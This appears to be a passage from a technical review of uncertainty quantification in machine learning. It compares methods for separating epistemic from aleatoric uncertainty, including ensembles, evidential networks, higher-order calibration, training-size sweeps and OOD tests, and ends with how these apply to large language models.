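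In regression, the bias ends up in the noise estimate. Suppose a network predicts a mean $m$ and a noise variance $s$ for an input whose true mean is $f$ and true noise variance is $\sigma^2$. Apart from a constant, its average log loss is

$$\frac{\sigma^2+(f-m)^2}{2s}+\frac12\log s,$$

which is smallest at $s=\sigma^2+(f-m)^2$. If the true mean is 10, the noise variance is 1 and strong regularisation holds the prediction at 7, the network learns a noise variance of 10. An ensemble of such networks would agree on 7 and report almost no epistemic uncertainty, although nine tenths of what it calls noise is its own error.

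Jiménez and colleagues tested this on a synthetic curve that swings rapidly on the left, where noise is low, and slowly on the right, where noise is high. As a reference, they drew 20 datasets, trained ten networks on each and measured how much the predictions varied. The table gives averages for 100 and 500 training examples. The spread is the square root of the average epistemic variance, so all the columns have the same units.

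| Method | Spread, 100 | Spread, 500 | Bias, 100 | Bias, 500 | Error in noise estimate, 100 | Error in noise estimate, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
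| Evidential regression | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

The deep ensemble's spread was smaller than its bias at both sample sizes, and well below the variation in the reference. On the left of the curve, its noise estimate was too high where there was almost no noise, and its epistemic uncertainty was low where its predictions were wrong. Evidential regression, the version of EDL for numerical outcomes, gave higher uncertainty with more data, and its noise estimate got worse.

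Jiménez and colleagues also write that more data do not correct the misestimated noise. Their averages don't support this: with more data, the deep ensemble's bias fell by a third and its error in the noise estimate fell by half. The claim is based on the left side of the curve, and the largest sample had only 500 examples. Their advice to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds also has exceptions. With 100 examples, sampling from the posterior of a Bayesian neural network gave a variance about fifty times the reference value.

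The main argument does not depend on those claims. A model whose bias never disappears can satisfy asymptotic consistency as worded and still make wrong predictions, because the wording requires its estimated epistemic uncertainty to vanish and its estimated aleatoric uncertainty to persist. Only the stronger reading, which requires convergence to the true probabilities, rules this out.

### Entangled estimates

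If aleatoric and epistemic estimates measure different things, they should not always rise and fall together. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, checked this for twelve methods on ImageNet, using the entropy decomposition. The rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78 for every method and as high as 0.99. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve. They estimated that the dataset itself could explain a correlation of at most 0.45, so they concluded that the decomposition had failed.

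De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) dispute the use of correlation as a test in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They argue that ambiguous images may also be the ones a model has learned least about, so accurate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty would be correlated too. They state this as a theorem, but it holds only for strong correlations. If each estimate has a correlation of 0.9 with the quantity it targets, the estimates are certain to be positively correlated only when the two targets have a correlation above about 0.78.

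The CIFAR-10 test images, which have about fifty human labels each, meet that condition. Paplhám and colleagues used the labels to compute the noise in each image and the model's excess loss, and found that the two had a correlation of 0.87. A method whose estimates of the two are highly correlated could therefore be right on these images. On eight other image collections with repeated labels, the correlation was never above 0.62.

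*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) compares uncertainty estimates directly with known values. It keeps the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets but generates new outcomes from a known prior over functions, with known noise. Applying Bayes' rule to the same prior gives the correct posterior for each training sample. The paper's measure of epistemic uncertainty is the posterior variance plus the squared distance between the model's prediction and the posterior mean, so it includes the model's own error.

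Excess entanglement is the correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates minus the correlation between the true uncertainties. With posterior variance as the epistemic target, the true correlation averaged 0.42. The excess was −0.07 for deep ensembles, 0.15 for evidential networks, and 0.58 for one tree-based method, whose two estimates ranked the inputs identically. When the epistemic target included the model's error, the excess was positive for every method in the comparison.

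Low entanglement didn't guarantee accurate estimates. Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, with a Gaussian process method and a version of SNGP doing best. Every method's estimates tracked posterior variance better than they tracked the target that included the method's own error, as Jiménez and colleagues' argument predicts. Spectral normalization raised the correlation with that target by 0.10 to 0.11 for four methods that use a single network's features, and strong weight decay raised it by at most half as much. These gains are better evidence that preserving distances helps than the OOD benchmarks on images, where SNGP did worse than a plain network.

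Training the two estimates separately is another way to reduce entanglement. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses separate parameters for each, and trains the epistemic estimate on prediction error and the aleatoric estimate on label ambiguity. This lowered the correlation between them on five benchmarks without hurting accuracy. More usefully, the aleatoric estimates followed disagreement among annotators, while the epistemic estimates responded more to errors and to the amount of data.

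### The dispute over measures

Even a perfect posterior needs a formula to turn it into separate numbers for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues listed properties that such formulas should have and showed that mutual information lacks some of them. For example, epistemic uncertainty should be greatest when the second-order distribution is uniform. But in the earlier coin example, mutual information is higher when the coin is known to be either two-headed or two-tailed than when every bias is equally likely.

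Another property, which *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) also adopts, is that moving a distribution without changing its spread should not change the epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information does not have this property. Suppose one person thinks a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent, and another thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20 per cent. The ranges are equally wide, but the mutual information is 0.007 nats for the first and 0.021 for the second. Wimmer and colleagues accept that someone could defend this difference on the grounds that location matters as well as shape.

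Alamri and colleagues offer such a defence, arguing that the model and the loss function determine the uncertainty measures, so researchers should not choose them by axioms. The log loss penalises confusing 1 per cent with 10 per cent more than confusing 45 with 54, so the second person does have more to lose. Under the Brier score, epistemic uncertainty is twice the variance, or 0.0067 in both cases, and the location property holds.

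However, changing the loss can't make epistemic uncertainty greatest at the uniform second-order distribution, as long as the loss is strictly proper. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* notes that with such a loss, spreading out a second-order distribution without moving its average never lowers the epistemic uncertainty. A uniform distribution can always be spread out further in this way, by moving its probability to the extremes, where one outcome is certain. Anyone who thinks that the uniform distribution represents complete ignorance and should get the highest score therefore needs a different kind of measure.

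Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, would replace the two categories. They think researchers use them for too many different quantities, and start instead from a decision and its costs. If $p$ represents someone's beliefs about an unknown $z$, and $\ell(a,z)$ is the cost of action $a$, the uncertainty is the expected cost of the best action:

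$$h[p] \;=\; \min_a\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\big[\ell(a,z)\big].$$

Squared error gives the variance, log loss gives the entropy, and other losses give other measures of uncertainty. Suppose an unnecessary operation has a loss of 1 and a missed disease has a loss of 10. For a patient with a 50 per cent probability of disease, the best choice is to operate, with an expected loss of 0.5. For a patient with a 5 per cent probability, the best choice is to wait, also with an expected loss of 0.5. The two patients are equally uncertain for this decision, although their entropies are 0.693 and 0.199.

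The reducible part is then the amount by which $h$ would fall with more data. Bickford Smith and colleagues say that mutual information only estimates this amount, and that the estimate can be poor. For an untossed coin with a uniform prior, mutual information is 0.193 nats. If the coin is fair, the entropy of the prediction is 0.693 nats both before any tosses and after a million, so the actual reduction is zero. Mutual information is correct only on average over coins drawn from the prior, and only if the prior is right.

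A decision-based measure suits a hospital that knows how bad each kind of mistake would be. It suits a general requirement like asymptotic consistency less well, because the expected reduction in uncertainty from more data also goes to zero for a model that settles on a wrong answer. Bickford Smith and colleagues accept that we can't tell whether a model is trustworthy from its uncertainty alone, and must also compare its predictions with reality.

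### Several labels for the same input

Higher-order calibration, which Ahdritz and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies that comparison to the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Under ordinary calibration, half of all inputs given a 50 per cent probability of a label have that label. Higher-order calibration extends this idea to second-order distributions. Among all inputs for which the model outputs the same distribution $Q$, the true probabilities should follow $Q$.

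Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 images a 50 per cent probability of showing a cat. Perhaps every image is so blurred that half of all annotators would say "cat". Or perhaps 500 images are clearly cats and 500 clearly dogs, and the classifier can't tell them apart. With one label per image, about half the labels are "cat" either way. With two independent labels per image, the annotators agree on half the blurred images and on all the clear ones. The model's second-order distribution predicts this rate of agreement:

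$$P(\text{two labels agree}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\sum_k \theta_k^2\Big].$$

If a model puts all its belief on a probability of 50 per cent, it predicts that two labels of the same image will agree half the time. A uniform distribution predicts agreement two thirds of the time, and a belief split evenly between 0 and 100 per cent predicts complete agreement. An evidential network with $\lambda = 0.1$ and an average prediction of one half outputs Beta(6,6), which predicts 54 per cent agreement however much data the network was trained on. Two labels per image are enough to check the variance of $Q$, and more labels make it possible to check its shape in finer detail.

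If a model passes with enough labels, its aleatoric estimate equals the average true noise in each group of images, and its epistemic estimate measures how much the true probabilities differ within the group. Bias then counts as epistemic, as Jiménez and colleagues say it should. Paired labels would also reveal the failure of the ensembles in Young's hidden-bit experiment. The networks agreed on a probability of 50 per cent, which implies that two labels from the same task would match half the time, but they would match 82 per cent of the time.

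A model that puts every input in one group and reports the overall distribution of probabilities would pass the test, although it would be useless for telling inputs apart. Passing on familiar images also doesn't guarantee that a model would pass on unfamiliar ones. Many outcomes, such as whether a particular house sells this month, happen only once, so they can't provide repeated labels. Repeated labels of a photograph measure how ambiguous the image is to people, even though the animal was definitely a cat or a dog.

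Repeated labels can also reveal failures that don't show up in averages. Hofman and colleagues used them to check conformal prediction sets on images of mouse bone. Overall, the sets contained the right label about 90 per cent of the time. The target for each image is a set that covers at least 90 per cent of the annotators' votes, but only 74 to 79 per cent of the images had such a set, depending on the method.

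### Training-size sweeps

The most direct test of asymptotic consistency is to train on increasing amounts of data and track the epistemic and aleatoric estimates. De Jong and colleagues trained networks on between 1 and 100 per cent of several datasets, expecting the epistemic estimate to fall and the aleatoric one to stay constant. In a second experiment, they shuffled a growing share of the labels, expecting the aleatoric estimate to rise and the epistemic one to stay constant.

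With a deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate passed both tests. It followed the changes in accuracy as the dataset grew, and its correlation with the effect of label noise was only 0.015. The aleatoric estimate failed, as its correlation with the effect of dataset size was 0.947. On CIFAR-10, the aleatoric estimate rose as the training set grew.

Part of this failure comes from the test, which exact Bayesian inference would also fail. In the fair-coin table, the exact Bayesian estimate of aleatoric uncertainty rises from 0.500 nats to 0.693 as tosses accumulate, although the coin never changes. The estimate stays constant only on average over many coins drawn from the prior. The label-noise test has a similar flaw in regression. The average of $n$ measurements with noise variance $\sigma^2$ has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, so doubling the noise variance doubles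 the epistemic variance, and a correct method's epistemic estimate should double too.

The results also depended on whether the networks were pre-trained. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks on CIFAR-10, all starting from the same ImageNet pre-trained weights. Their epistemic estimates were very small, and the correlation of those estimates with the effect of label noise was 0.985, compared with 0.312 for networks trained from scratch. The aleatoric estimate fell with more data instead of rising. The shared starting weights probably kept the networks from disagreeing much. A developer who fine-tunes a pre-trained model therefore can't rely on other people's sweeps of networks trained from scratch.

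A sweep can reveal that a method's uncertainty fails to respond to data, as it did for evidential networks. It can't show that the uncertainty goes to zero or is the right size. It also can't detect networks whose predictions converge on a wrong answer, so it needs to be combined with a comparison against known probabilities or repeated labels.

### Tests with unfamiliar inputs

AUROC for OOD inputs is the usual test of distributional awareness. It depends only on the ranking of the scores, so it can't test asymptotic consistency, and it doesn't cover rare inputs inside the training distribution.

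The choice of unfamiliar inputs can change which method performs best. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on chemical measurements of white wines and used red wines as the out-of-distribution (OOD) set. They repeated the test on red and white wines matched for Mahalanobis distance from the training data, so that the red wines differed mainly in how their features combined.

| Epistemic score | AUROC, all red wines | AUROC, matched for distance |
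|---|---|---|
| Latent Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Evidential network | 0.482 | 0.569 |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Classifier trained on both kinds of wine | 0.997 | 0.954 |

In the unmatched test, the ranking of methods had a correlation of about 0.78 with their ranking by true epistemic uncertainty. After matching, the correlation fell to between about 0 and 0.3, depending on the comparison. The deep ensemble ranked first, and the evidential network rose from last to fourth. The last row shows that a model trained on both kinds of wine could still easily distinguish the matched wines, so the low scores don't mean that the difference had disappeared.

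Mucsányi and colleagues found a similar effect with distorted ImageNet pictures. Mahalanobis distance was the best detector at the second of five distortion levels, the level they had trained it on, but it lost its advantage at the third. But the choice of OOD set matters less in some benchmarks. In Paplhám and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, methods ranked almost the same on near and far OOD images, with a correlation of 0.92.

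The Brier score on OOD inputs depends on the predicted probabilities themselves, so it can change when AUROC doesn't, as it did for DIP-EDL. With a uniform target, the score measures whether predictions are as cautious as they should be under the game against nature. But a model that always gives every class the same probability gets a perfect score, so the score is informative only alongside accuracy on familiar inputs.

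The uniform target also penalises sensible extrapolation. CIFAR-100 contains pickup trucks, which CIFAR-10's truck class excludes by design. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gets close to the worst possible score if it confidently labels a pickup as a truck.

### Tests based on decisions

Researchers also judge estimates of epistemic uncertainty by whether they help choose which examples to label. Paplhám and colleagues tested this with the model's true excess loss, which a perfect epistemic estimate would equal. On seven of their image datasets with repeated labels, choosing examples this way was about as good as choosing at random or somewhat worse. On a dataset of faces with estimated ages, it was better than random, but standard scores such as predictive entropy generally did better. A label is valuable if it improves the model across many inputs, and the input with the largest error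 may be so unusual that labeling it doesn't improve predictions on others. Poor results on this test therefore don't show that an epistemic estimate is wrong.

Separate estimates could still help in deciding when to withhold a prediction. Paplhám and colleagues proved that if someone wants to limit both the total loss and the part due to ignorance, the best score is a weighted sum

$$(1-\lambda)\,A + \lambda E, \qquad \tfrac12 \le \lambda \le 1,$$

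where $A$ is the true aleatoric uncertainty, $E$ is the true excess loss, and $\lambda$ depends on the limits. In practice, current estimates were too poor for this to matter much. In the two image collections where the parts clearly differed, combining a method's two estimates brought it only 4 and 9 per cent closer to the best possible result than using one of them alone.

### Large language models

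Few of these tests are easy to apply to large language models. An OOD test needs inputs from outside the training distribution, but developers rarely publish their training data, and a question that looks obscure may appear in it many times. A training-size sweep requires training the model from scratch repeatedly, which usually only its developer can afford. Fine-tuning on more examples is cheaper, but Rosso and colleagues found that it hardly changed a language model's epistemic uncertainty. The uniform target for the Brier score has no obvious equivalent for free-text answers.

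Researchers therefore measure uncertainty from the answers. Hofman and colleagues' software includes semantic entropy, which measures total uncertainty by generating several answers to a question, grouping those that mean the same thing and computing the entropy over the groups. To split this total, the software uses input clarification, which rewrites an ambiguous question in several more specific ways. Disagreement between the answers to these versions counts as aleatoric uncertainty, and the rest counts as epistemic. Under this definition, doubt about how a fair coin will land is epistemic, because no rewording of the question would settle it. The paper demonstrates these tools on a language model but doesn't test whether the uncertainty falls with training data or rises for unfamiliar questions.

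Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, doubt that an exact split is possible. They cite evidence that aleatoric estimates detect OOD inputs about as well as epistemic ones, and that epistemic estimates predict disagreement among annotators about as well as aleatoric ones. That evidence comes largely from image classifiers, and the quantities may still be separable even if the estimates are entangled. Repeated labels are the most promising test for language models, because they don't require access to the training data. Researchers could ask questions whose answers have known probabilities, or collect many independent human answers to each question, and compare those probabilities or answers with the model's second-order distribution. This would test the split on those questions, but without the training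 data researchers couldn't tell which questions were unfamiliar to the model.
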